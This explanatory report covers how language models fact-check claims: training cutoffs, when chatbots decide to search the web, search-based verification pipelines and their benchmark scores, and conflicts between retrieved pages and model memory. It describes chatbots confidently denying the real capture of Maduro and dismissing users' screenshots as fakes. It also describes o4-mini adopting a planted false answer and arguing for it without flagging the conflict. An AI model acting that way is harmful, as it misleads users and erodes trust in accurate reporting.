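In RealFactBench, the share of true claims clearly varies between types of claim. Yang and colleagues describe the labels as imbalanced, and all seven models have a higher MCC for the whole benchmark than for any single task. GPT-4o's MCC is 0.292 overall but only 0.190 for general facts, 0.167 for rumours and −0.001 for news events. An overall MCC can be higher than all of its parts only if the parts have different shares of true claims. If general facts are mostly true and rumours mostly false, for example, a judge can score well overall by believing everything that sounds like a textbook and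 rejecting everything that sounds like a rumour.

The claims from before 2024 probably include most of the general facts, while those from 2025 are more likely to be rumours and news. Some of the sharp fall in scores may therefore come from losing the easy contrast between general facts and rumours or news, and the earlier scores may overstate how well the models judged old news. The models still scored poorly on the 2025 claims.

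### Event dates and later updates

Another possible explanation for Saju and colleagues' results is that a claim can be newer than the event it describes. For example, He and colleagues collected 901 claims that fact-checkers had reviewed in the last quarter of 2025. One was about a law on emergency care that Ronald Reagan signed in 1986, and another was about an English town that cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks in 2022 for the sake of a visiting walrus. A model with a 2024 cutoff could have read about both events.

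To estimate how common such claims are, He and colleagues asked six models to write fact-checks from memory and compared the facts in them with those in the published fact-checks. By this measure, the share of claims potentially checkable from memory ranged from 17% for GPT-5.2 to 29% for Qwen3.5. These estimates are rough because the method probably responds to similar phrasing as well as to knowledge. GPT-4o-mini reached 23%, more than GPT-5.2, although its training data ended almost two years earlier.

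In a follow-up on 3,033 claims from August 2024 to February 2025, Saju and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out the claims that referred to a specific event after the cutoff. GPT-4o's accuracy was 83.5% on these and 81.7% on the others, so claims about old events don't explain its good results. But it gave a verdict on only 917 of the 1,970 claims about new events, so it judged only 39% of them correctly. It may have answered mainly the easy ones, such as those that general knowledge could refute.

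Saju and colleagues also suggest that OpenAI may have updated its models with newer information after the official cutoff. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023) offers a similar explanation for finding no sudden drop in the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Updates may have helped with events soon after the cutoff, but they don't explain the follow-up well. Saju and colleagues list a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 and a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. If they used the same versions again, neither model could have learned about events from August 2024 onwards. Updates also don't explain why Yang and colleagues found such a steep fall for GPT-4o.

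Most likely, GPT-4o judged new events poorly, and its accuracy looked good because it rejected most claims, most claims were false, and it skipped about half of the difficult ones. The studies don't prove this, because neither reports recall separately for true and false claims before and after the cutoff. Fontana and colleagues, whom He and colleagues cite, found in *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) that performance declined after the cutoff only for true claims, which fits this explanation. But even with a fact-checking article to read, the larger models in that study did worse on true news than on false news, so a lack of knowledge can't be the only reason models reject true claims.

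### Newer models

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are now old models, and the scores above can't simply be applied to their successors. The studies from 2026 cover newer models, but they mostly test fact-checking systems that also search the web or receive evidence. *VeriTaS* (2026), a benchmark by Rothermel and colleagues with new claims every quarter, still finds that scores on claims from before the cutoff substantially overestimate real-world performance. All six models tested had web search, and all scored lower on claims they probably could not check from memory. Macro F1 fell from 0.61 to 0.50 for Gemini 3.0 Flash and from 0.58 to 0.53 for GPT-5.2, though the drop for GPT-5.2 was not statistically significant.

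Measuring how strongly a model such as GPT-6 Astra tends to answer "false" would require testing it without search and reporting recall separately for true and false claims.

Relevant evidence can make the cutoff matter much less. In *CAAFC* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B was given external evidence and judged 196 claims newer than the model. Its accuracy was 91%, about the same as on older claims.

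## Deciding whether to search the web

Chatbots that can search the web don't do so for every question. An automatic step called search routing decides whether to search. If it wrongly skips a search, the model answers only from what it learned in training, even when the right answer has been widely reported. To the user, the resulting error looks the same as one from a model without web access.

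### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

American forces attacked Caracas early on 3 January 2026 and captured President Maduro. The news was online within hours. Fortune carried an Associated Press report by Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) time-stamped 8:35 a.m. Eastern time.

Brian Barrett, the executive editor of Wired, asked several chatbots about the raid that day. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University quotes their answers in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", and Perplexity, a search engine that answers in prose, said that no credible reporting supported the premise of the question. Gary Marcus, a critic of language models and one of the people Barrett asked for an explanation, writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

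ChatGPT also attributed users' confusion to "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation", among other causes. Perplexity answered that the claims "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios rather than factual events". Levante-EMV's *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026) reports that some users sent ChatGPT screenshots of the news as proof, and it called them fakes.

This does more harm than an answer such as "I have no information about that", which leaves users free to look elsewhere. A user who believes the explanation has a reason to stop looking and to distrust the outlets that reported the event correctly. The explanation was also plausible, because fake pictures of the real event were circulating, and somebody who had spotted one could easily conclude that the capture was fake too. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*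 traced some of them to Google's AI tools. The Tow Center worries that confident denials convince people they have been manipulated. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, people believed true headlines less after a model had wrongly labelled them false, which suggests that the worry is justified.

### Was the cutoff to blame?

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior", because the training data of the ChatGPT version it used ended in September 2024. The Tow Center disagreed, and its argument has four steps:

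1. If the cutoff were the real limit, ChatGPT's answers would be out of date every time.
2. On 5 January the Tow Center gave ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly.
3. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days.
4. The fault on 3 January therefore lay in the decision whether to search.

The first three steps show that an old cutoff doesn't rule out a correct answer. The Tow Center's conclusion also assumes that a search on 3 January would have found the news and that ChatGPT didn't run one. There is good evidence that a search would have worked. The Associated Press had reported the capture that morning, and other chatbots got it right on the same day, although their training data must also have ended before the raid.

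It is less certain that ChatGPT didn't search. The retest came two days later, when far more had been published, which made both deciding to search and searching easier. OpenAI may also have changed the product without retraining the model. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading Barrett's question and found that OpenAI had "apparently already patched" the problem. But Levante-EMV reported that the denials went on for most of the day and stopped only about 24 hours later. Both reports could be true if answers varied between runs, or between free and paid accounts. A single retest can't distinguish such variation from a patch.

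In another test, for an article updated on 5 January, Republic World (2026) put the same questions to four chatbots. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture. ChatGPT drew on news reports but still treated the capture as speculative, so it had apparently searched the web and made its error afterwards.

A better test would be to ask the same question many times within an hour, with search forced on in half of the runs. If denials appeared only in the runs without forced search, the cause would be routing. Without such a test, a missed search is the most likely explanation for ChatGPT's answer to Wired, since the answer contained nothing from that day's news.

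Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center takes this to mean that the system spent less computing power on the question and may have answered from stale data. If so, the routing failed for a reason unrelated to what the model knew. Dwyer's explanation also suggests a particular risk for breaking news, because a true report of an extraordinary event can resemble a hoax.

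Wired and the Tow Center also disagree about who is responsible. Wired advised users to remember that chatbots are likely to be stuck in the past, while the Tow Center calls a failure to search on a plain question about current events a "product defect". The Tow Center has the better argument, because users can't see or control most of what determines whether a chatbot searches. A model without search can be expected to deny a recent event, but the companies sell a product with search. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* promised that ChatGPT "will choose to search the web based on what you ask". That is a promise to choose well, and few questions need a search more than whether the United States has just invaded a country.

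In *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, OpenAI now says only that the chatbot "may search the web automatically" when a question would benefit from current information. Users can also select Search themselves, within the limits of their plan, but someone who trusts the first answer has no reason to do so.

### What triggers a search

Companies don't disclose how their chatbots' routing works. OpenAI tells developers who build on its models that the model "can choose to search the web or not" depending on the prompt. Researchers can therefore study this choice by sending the same prompts to different models.

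Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave models 1,000 prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT, half of which had originally led to a search. When a model chose to search, the researchers also had it answer the same prompt without search. Another language model then rated the factual accuracy of both answers from 1 to 5.

| Model | Prompts that led to a search | Accuracy rating with search | Same prompts without search |
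|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched almost six times as often as GPT-5.3-chat, but its searches didn't improve its rating. The ratings are rough, since on a sample of 30 answers the judge came within one point of the human raters' median for factual accuracy only 67% of the time. If the judge lacked recent news, it may also have marked correct new facts as errors.

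Part of the difference in how often models search comes from their instructions. Outsiders have extracted and published the search instructions of several OpenAI models. GPT-5.3-chat's instructions call for a search on news, election results and government office-holders, and whenever a user asks for a fact-check. Under the older o4-mini's instructions, the model must search for any question about current events in politics and should "err on the side of over-browsing". When Amani and colleagues swapped the two sets of instructions, o4-mini searched on 478 prompts instead of 634, and GPT-5.3-chat searched on 169 instead of 140. Most of the gap between the two models remained, so a developer who writes "always search for political news" into the instructions can't assume that the model will comply.

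The wording of the question matters too. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about facts in news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training data ended, and 200 about general knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and on only 1% of the others. But many of the news questions contained a cue such as a year, "recent" or "latest". The researchers compared the search rates on news questions with and without one:

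| Model | With a time cue | Without a time cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% |

The two groups of questions may differ in other ways, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. The researchers ran each question only once, and their topics were technology, health, business and entertainment, not politics. If the pattern holds for politics, it is a problem for fact-checking, because people who repeat a political claim often leave out the date. For example, "American forces have captured Maduro" contains none of the cues on the researchers' list.

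Cost and delay count against searching. OpenAI and Anthropic charge developers $10 for 1,000 searches, or one cent each. Whether a search is worth a cent depends on a simple comparison:

chance that the search prevents an error × cost of the error > cost of the search.

If a search costs one cent and a fact-checking service values an avoided error at one dollar, searching is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 1% chance of preventing an error. Searches on claims about current politics nearly always meet that threshold. The calculation is different for a general chatbot because most of its users want something else, such as help with an email. In the conversations that ChatGPT users donated to Amani and colleagues, only about 6% of replies involved a search, though the share has risen over time.

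### Recognising an unknown event

The comparison requires an estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong, and a model that makes this estimate itself faces a circular problem. To identify the need to search for Maduro's capture, it has to treat its information about Venezuela as possibly out of date. But it has no information about the capture, which is the event that made the rest outdated. Its training data contains years of text naming Maduro as president, which supports high confidence in the old answer.

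A model's confidence can be a useful signal for older facts. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) asked four OpenAI and Anthropic models 783 questions about facts from before their cutoffs and had them state their confidence. Without search, stated confidence differed from accuracy by only 8 to 14 percentage points on average. But a model's confidence that Maduro was in power would have been justified on 2 January and wrong on 3 January, even though the model had not changed.

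A model can decide to search based on the kind of claim, even without information about the event. Presidents can lose office, and the model's training data ended a year or more ago. Those two facts are enough to justify a search, even if the training data doesn't mention a raid.

A model may identify a need for more information and still not search. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test, Mistral Small had a search tool but did not use it on 152 of the news questions, and on 90 of these it chose "not enough information". When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) likewise found that models' judgments about whether they needed help did not consistently predict whether they used a tool.

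In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), first asking models whether they needed a tool changed their decision on up to nearly half of the samples. But their answers were a poor guide to whether they needed the tool, so asking doesn't necessarily improve the decision. The tests included arithmetic and questions about common misconceptions, which are easier to assess from memory than last night's news.

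### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to put today's date in the model's instructions. Without it, a model may treat the present as close to the end of its training data and mistake later reports for fiction. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, gave no answer to 79 of the news questions on which it had apparently searched, and in 31 of those cases it mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date. Pathirage and Srijomkwan didn't include the date in their instructions, though they suspect that a fault in their software kept the search results from the model. They didn't test whether adding the date helps. It should at least let a model work out how much time has passed since its cutoff, but the model must still determine whether a claim might be affected.

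A separate, smaller program called a classifier can decide whether to search, instead of the model. It reads only the question and estimates whether the answer could have changed recently. Developers can train it on old questions whose answers did change, such as who leads a country or whether a war is going on, so it doesn't need to know about the latest event. It can also err on the side of searching, since an unnecessary search does little harm and a missed one can lead to a false denial. It is less reliable for claims that look like settled history, such as an allegation about an old event based on a newly released document. Perplexity's fraud flag also shows that an automatic label can cause a system to mishandle a legitimate question.

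The simplest solution for a tool that only checks political claims is to search every time. OpenAI offers developers an older interface in which the model always retrieves information from the web before it answers. In the newer interface, the model chooses whether to search. Developers can also restrict its search tool to stored pages, so a search may miss that morning's news.

Searching every time can make a model worse at withholding judgment on claims that nobody can settle yet. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search made models more accurate on questions that had an answer but worse at declining those that had none, including questions with false premises and questions whose answer is unknown. Models declined more reliably when the search results contained evidence against an answer. A fact-checking tool that always searches therefore needs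 a rule for withholding a verdict when the results are inconclusive.

Kale's work gives an idea of how much the decision to search affects accuracy. In August 2026 he asked the same four models 288 questions about facts that had changed after their cutoffs, such as who currently runs a company. He first let the models decide whether to search. He then had ordinary software search Google for every question and give the model a summary of the top two results.

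| Model | Questions on which the model chose to search | Accuracy when the model chose | Accuracy when software always searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 66.2% | 88.1% |

The models searched on most of the questions, probably helped by words such as "currently" in the wording. They got none right when they didn't search. GPT-5 didn't search on 7.9% of the questions, so missed searches can explain at most 7.9 of the 19.5 percentage points it gained when software always searched. Most of the gain must come from differences in the queries, the search engines and the text the models received.

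## How search-based fact-checking systems reach a verdict

As Kale's test showed, a lot can go wrong after a system decides to search. Fact-checking systems establish the date and meaning of the claim, split it into questions, write search queries, choose and read pages, weigh the findings and give a verdict. A mistake at one step carries over to the next.

### One claim, step by step

*ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a system of this kind built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. Its example is a claim from AVeriTeC, the collection Lu and Setiawan also used. The speaker mocks Donald Trump for calling climate change a hoax, suggesting a nuclear bomb over the Atlantic to stop hurricanes, and saying the biggest problem in the Revolutionary War was a shortage of airports.

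ClaimCheck first looks for an existing fact-check. It enters the claim into Google, keeps articles from 17 news and fact-checking sites such as PolitiFact and Snopes, and drops any that appeared after the claim. The model reads the articles in turn until it finds a relevant one, and a summary of that article becomes the evidence. Articles that rate several claims cause errors because the model may pick up the wrong claim's rating.

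If nothing matches, the model rewrites the claim to include its speaker, its date and the web address where it appeared, because a search engine can't otherwise identify who "he" refers to. The rewriting can distort the meaning. Another test claim was that Trump had called $15 an hour too much for essential workers. The model misread this as a claim that Joe Biden had commented on Trump's statement, found no proof of that and answered "refuted". Biden was presumably the speaker, and adding his name may have caused the error.

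The model then generates questions about the claim. For the first claim, the questions are whether Trump called climate change a hoax, whether he proposed the bomb, and whether he named a lack of airports as the main problem of the war. Putta and colleagues don't set a number of questions, because a quota can lead a model to produce near-duplicates. Without a quota, however, a small model sometimes leaves part of a claim unchecked.

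The verdict also depends on how the system words its questions. In a speech in July 2019, Trump said that the revolutionary army "took over the airports". If a speaker exaggerates this blunder into a complaint about a shortage of airports, a model that searches only for that complaint may find nothing and conclude that the speaker invented the story. The system is also more likely to make a mistake when a claim has several parts. If it answers each of three questions correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all three right only 0.9³ = 73% of the time.

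The system shortens each question into a search query, because long queries return worse results. It takes the top five pages from Google and filters out those posted or updated after the claim. The filter seems imperfect, since one page in the researchers' illustration is a press release that names Lee Zeldin as head of the Environmental Protection Agency, a post he took in 2025, two years after AVeriTeC came out.

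Yao and Sun (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, found that search greatly reduced the number of claims a model could not assess but increased the number of wrong assessments, partly because some results were irrelevant or poor. The models did worse on local news than on national or international news.

ClaimCheck's model reads the pages one at a time and moves on to the next question once a page answers the current one. If a page doesn't answer the question but is highly relevant to the claim, the model saves it and keeps reading. It discards everything else. A second check then removes material unrelated to the claim, but it sometimes removes useful evidence too. The share of claims with some evidence fell from 98% before this check to 70% after it.

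Finally, the model weighs the remaining evidence and chooses one of four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence and cherry-picking. The Trump claim shows why this can be hard even with good evidence, since one label has to cover all three parts of the claim. Trump did call climate change a hoax, the bomb story rests on unnamed sources and he denied it, and the remark about airports is an exaggeration.

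Putta and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts and found that the model had often retrieved useful evidence and understood it, but then chose the wrong label. For a claim that face masks caused most deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic, the model wrote that the evidence supported the view that masks did *not* cause most of the deaths, then answered "supported". In other cases, such as a warning about a scam with fake bank cards, it found no evidence and answered "refuted". Models make the same error about events they have never read about, and searching did not prevent it in these cases.

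### What the steps achieve

ClaimCheck gave the right verdict on 62.6% of AVeriTeC's 500 development claims. The recall figures in *OpenFC* imply that fact-checkers had refuted 305 of those claims, so a judge that always answered "refuted" would have scored 61%, almost as high as ClaimCheck. That judge's macro F1 would have been only 0.19, but Putta and colleagues report just accuracy for ClaimCheck, so the two can't be compared on that measure.

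The system found an existing fact-check for 15.8% of the claims and judged 75.9% of those correctly. On the rest its accuracy must have been about 60%. Without the matching step, overall accuracy fell to 59.8%, a loss of 2.8 points. (The paper's introduction puts the gain from matching at 5.1 points, which doesn't fit its own results.)

The researchers also changed only the model that gives the verdict. The best model was one they had fine-tuned (trained further) on the verdicts for AVeriTeC's training claims.

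| Model giving the verdict | Accuracy with ClaimCheck's evidence | Accuracy from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 62.6% | not tested |
| Phi-4 | 49.4% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 39.6% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.0% | 26.0% |

GPT-4o did worse with the evidence than without it. Putta and colleagues explain that models without fine-tuning tend to choose "not enough evidence" even when the evidence is sufficient. Fine-tuning more than doubled the small model's accuracy. Some of that gain may come from better judgment, and some probably comes from familiarity with the benchmark, including learning that most of its claims are false.

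### A model that chooses its own searches

ClaimCheck writes all its questions before it has read anything, so it cannot base new questions on what it finds. Other systems search in rounds. DEFAME, which *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) uses as its main baseline, plans a search, adds what it finds to a record and then plans the next search. Its developers guide these steps with instructions and software. *OpenFC* instead trains a small model, Qwen3-8B, to choose each step.

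At each turn, the model writes brief reasoning and then searches, opens a page or stops with a verdict. A search returns titles and extracts. Opening a page returns a summary that another model has written for a stated purpose, so an error in the summary can mislead the judging model. The judging model can search or open pages up to 30 times in total. On the airports claim, it could learn from an extract that Trump's remark came from a 2019 speech and then look for the transcript.

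The training had two stages. In the first, a larger search model worked through claims, and GPT-5.1 approved or changed each step except the first before the software carried it out. GPT-5.1 did not see the correct verdict. The researchers kept 4,361 runs that reached the right verdict after more than three calls, and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate them.

The second stage used 7,483 claims that this model had got wrong at least once in three tries. It made eight attempts at each claim, and training made the steps of the better attempts more likely. Each attempt earned

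reward = 1 for a correct verdict + *w* × a bonus of up to 0.15 + 0.05 for a valid format.

The weight *w* favours short searches:

*w* = 2^(−⌊(*t* − *t*_min)/2⌋),

where *t* is the number of calls in the attempt, *t*_min is the lowest number in any correct attempt with more than three calls, and the brackets mean rounding down. If *t*_min is 5, an attempt with 5 or 6 calls has a weight of 1, one with 7 calls has a weight of 1/2, and one with 9 calls has 1/4. Attempts with three calls or fewer get no bonus, so the model can't earn it by guessing early. The bonus is also small enough that a long search with the right verdict always beats a short one with the wrong verdict.

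*OpenFC* also compares the trained model with several models from 2026. The table shows the results on AVeriTeC and on ClaimPlus, a set of 160 claims from November 2023 to January 2025 that the model had not trained on.

| System | AVeriTeC accuracy | AVeriTeC macro F1 | ClaimPlus accuracy | ClaimPlus macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, from memory | 53.4% | 0.36 | 51.3% | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 61.4% | 0.43 | 45.6% | 0.40 |
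| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from memory | 58.6% | 0.40 | 49.4% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 with its own web search | 77.0% | 0.49 | 66.9% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B with search, untrained | 57.8% | 0.42 | 55.0% | 0.46 |
| OpenFC (Qwen3-8B, trained) | 75.4% | 0.52 | 65.6% | 0.62 |
| ClaimCheck with GPT-5.1 | 47.4% | 0.35 | 45.0% | 0.41 |
| DEFAME with GPT-5.1 | 60.0% | 0.44 | 50.6% | 0.46 |

ClaimCheck scored 15 points lower here than in its developers' test, even though the rerun used GPT-5.1, a much stronger model than the Qwen2.5-7B they used. The most likely reason is that the rerun lacked the fine-tuned verdict model.

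Across all six collections in the study, the trained model averaged 70.4% accuracy, against 65.0% for GPT-5.4 with search. Almost all of that lead comes from the three collections that also supplied the model's training claims, where it averaged 84.1% against 73.8%. On the other three, the averages were 56.7% and 56.1%. Roughly matching GPT-5.4 is still a good result for an 8-billion-parameter model, but the evidence doesn't show that it is a better fact-checker on unfamiliar material.

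### A test with 6,000 claims

DeVerna and colleagues published the largest of these experiments in July 2026, in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek using PolitiFact's six grades. The main comparison covers 6,137 claims. Each model judged every claim in a fresh conversation, with randomness set to zero and any web search left on its default settings.

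The table gives macro F1 for ten of the models. "Summaries" means the model also received the six closest entries from the researchers' archive of PolitiFact articles.

| Model | Memory | Web search | Summaries | Web search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
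| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | – | 0.89 | – |
| o3-mini | 0.27 | – | 0.90 | – |
| o1 | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | – | 0.84 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |

The standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 when they answered from memory. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, but this can't supply missing facts, and they scored only 0.06 higher on average. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.12 higher than GPT-4o, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 0.03 lower than the ordinary Flash model.

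Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but it lowered the scores of both Gemini models. DeVerna and colleagues note that the Gemini models almost never cited a web page. Gemini 2.0 Flash cited one in 14 of its 6,137 answers. It may rarely have searched. If so, the problem was in search routing, and the result is little evidence of how well Gemini reads what it finds.

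The summaries helped every model. The average improvement was 233%, but that figure depends heavily on how low the models started. With nine summaries, Llama 3.2 11B rose 351%, from 0.15 to 0.66, which was still below the 0.76 where GPT-4o with web search started. GPT-4o with web search rose 21%, to 0.92. The number of summaries made little difference, because the right one was usually first.

### Is access to evidence the bottleneck?

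DeVerna and colleagues conclude that language models are limited mainly by whether they have the right information, and much less by how they reason over it. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because PolitiFact's own verdict on the claim being tested was among the six summaries 98% of the time. A model could therefore score well by recognising the matching summary and copying its last line.

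The scores suggest that copying played a large part. *Fact-check?* (2026) describes a study in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 social media posts and agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time. With six summaries, GPT-4o matched PolitiFact's exact grade on 86% of the claims. The posts and probably the rating scales differed, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, a judge who had only the underlying evidence seems unlikely to agree with PolitiFact so much more often than professionals agree with one another.

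Web search offered a similar shortcut, since 46% of GPT-4o's answers linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim. Not every model could use the shortcut, however. Llama 3.2 3B scored only 0.38 even though its input nearly always included the verdict. The best system, GPT-4o with both search and summaries, made mostly minor errors. It recognised at least 93% of the claims in every grade except "Pants on Fire", where it recognised 64%. Claims with that grade accounted for about 60% of its errors, and many of these errors were probably about whether a false claim was also ridiculous.

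A stricter test would leave the matching article out of the archive, or keep it and delete the verdict. *OpenFC* comes closest to this, since its software filtered pages by date and blocked a long list of fact-checking sites. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AVeriTeC rose from 57.8% to 75.4% after training, with the same search tools. Across the six collections, the untrained model made about two calls per claim and the trained one about nine. Making more calls doesn't alone explain the gain, because another model in the comparison, MiroThink, made 17 calls and had a lower average accuracy, 60.5%. Asking good questions and drawing the right conclusion from the pages also matter. ClaimCheck's results support this, since changing only the verdict model changed accuracy by more than 30 points.

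A model without search does seem to be limited mainly by its lack of access to information. On AVeriTeC, GPT-4o from 2024 scored 53.2% from memory in ClaimCheck's test, and GPT-5.4 from 2026 scored 53.4% in OpenFC's. The prompts differed, but nearly two years of progress had no visible effect. Web search added almost 24 points to GPT-5.4's score. Some of that gain may again come from copying published fact-checks, because the researchers filtered only the search tools they supplied, and GPT-5.4 used its own. On ClaimPlus, it identified every supported claim and never gave that label to another claim, which is easier to explain if it had found the fact-checks.

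Search improves accuracy on only some subjects. In the same study, it lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 61.5% to 55.9% on health claims and from 48.6% to 45.6% on climate claims.

These are the most useful results for models from 2026, because the newest models in the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues date from early 2025. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports another recent result, in which GPT-5.4 mini rated how misleading 2,159 PolitiFact claims were, from 0 to 1. True claims averaged 0.66, which is high for true claims, and false ones averaged 0.92. With a threshold of 0.86 between true and false, macro F1 was 0.70. The researchers chose the threshold after seeing these scores, so it would probably work less well on new claims. Neither study used all six of PolitiFact's grades, so they can't show how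 much the earlier scores would improve with a newer model.

The experiment's best condition isn't available for breaking claims, because fact-checkers haven't yet written about them. This holds even if the archive is updated continuously, as *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's summary of the study, says it must be. DeVerna and colleagues found that scores hardly changed with the year of the fact-check, but their archive held the fact-check articles for all those years. On a breaking claim, a system has to work from ordinary reporting, so OpenFC's 66% on ClaimPlus is the better guide to its performance. Even that figure may be optimistic, because fact-checkers had managed to reach a verdict on most of those claims.

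### When a page contradicts the model's memory

A search can also return the right page without changing the model's answer. Suppose a model learned in training that Myanmar is under a state of emergency, and the search returns a page reporting that the emergency has ended. Both affect the answer, which won't necessarily reflect the newer information.

Experiments have produced very different estimates of how often models follow a text that contradicts their memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reviews several of them. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped one name for another in a passage, and models kept to the remembered answer 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave models a fluent, coherent text that contradicted their memory, and the models followed it 96% of the time. The review attributes the gap to the quality of the text. Quantity also helps.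 When Chen and colleagues supplied 50 to 100 passages, models fell back on memory less than 3.6% of the time. Models are therefore likely to follow coherent reports from several news outlets over their own memory.

News reports about a change usually mention what was true before, which makes it harder for models to update their answers. An article about Maduro's capture, for example, repeatedly calls him Venezuela's president. *BlindToChange* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment with real corrective documents in which models updated more often than earlier studies had suggested. But they were more likely to fail when their original wrong answer also appeared in the text. Ouyang and colleagues (2025) found that outdated documents made answers worse, even when the model also had current documents about the same facts.

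In a more recent experiment, *BlindToChange* (Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle facts that contradict what they remember. The researchers put the updated facts in the prompt, so the models didn't have to find them. Models sometimes did worse with the correct facts than without them, and the harm grew as a single chain of reasoning involved more contradictions. Political claims often need such chains. To check whether a new minister has broken a promise made by her party's leader, a model may have to update who the minister is, who leads the party and what the current policy says. If it updates only two of the three, it can mix old and new facts and reach a conclusion that was never true.

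Sometimes a model searches but never opens a page that contradicts what it learned in training. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) studies facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff among its models. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered only 24 of 103 open questions about these facts. The paper counts outdated answers separately from searches in which the model opened no page, which helps developers decide what to change. A model that relies on the extracts in a results list needs to open more pages, while one that reads the page and still repeats the old fact needs a different fix.

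Giving the model a date is an easy way to partly correct its preference for outdated facts. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines cases in which four open models had learned both an old and a new fact, such as two successive holders of an office, and preferred the old one. Putting a date before the question recovered the newer answer in 61% to 81% of these cases. This figure doesn't apply to events after the cutoff, because the models had to know the newer fact already. The result does suggest that establishing a claim's date at the start of a pipeline helps with more than filtering search results.

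A developer could instead tell the model always to believe the page, but pages can be wrong. In another experiment in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of questions correctly on tasks that relied on its own knowledge, but only 33.7% when given highly plausible text that contradicted that knowledge. In a political example from *FutureBench* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini was asked whom Joe Biden had nominated as health secretary in 2020 and correctly named Xavier Becerra. Under a prompt labelled "Verify", it switched to Julian Castro, a false name researchers had planted in a passage.

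The researchers then looked at 31 cases from after the cutoff in which o4-mini had abandoned a correct answer in this way. They asked it to state what it knew and whether the passage agreed before answering. Its responses did not mention the earlier answer or flag a conflict, and some of the longer ones argued for the false claim. A user may therefore get no warning of the error from the model's explanation. These cases don't show how common the error is, because the researchers chose only cases where it had occurred.

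## How reliable the retrieved sources are

Models usually follow a coherent page over what they learned in training, so a false page can easily produce a false verdict. Their answers also tend to cite many pages. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reports 1,571,181 citations in 151,872 answers that seven AI products gave to questions about the midterm elections, or about ten per answer. A reader may take ten links for ten separate pieces of evidence, although all ten pages could be based on a single post.

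### What makes a page good evidence

Four properties matter, and a page can have some of them without the others:

- Reliability of the outlet: how often its reports turn out to be accurate.
- Closeness to the event: whether the writer saw it, spoke to the people involved or read the documents, or only summarised somebody else's article.
- Date: whether the page is recent enough to cover the event. An accurate article from 2 January 2026 that names Maduro as president is no evidence against his capture the next day.
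- Independence: whether the writer got the information by a different route from the writers of the other pages.

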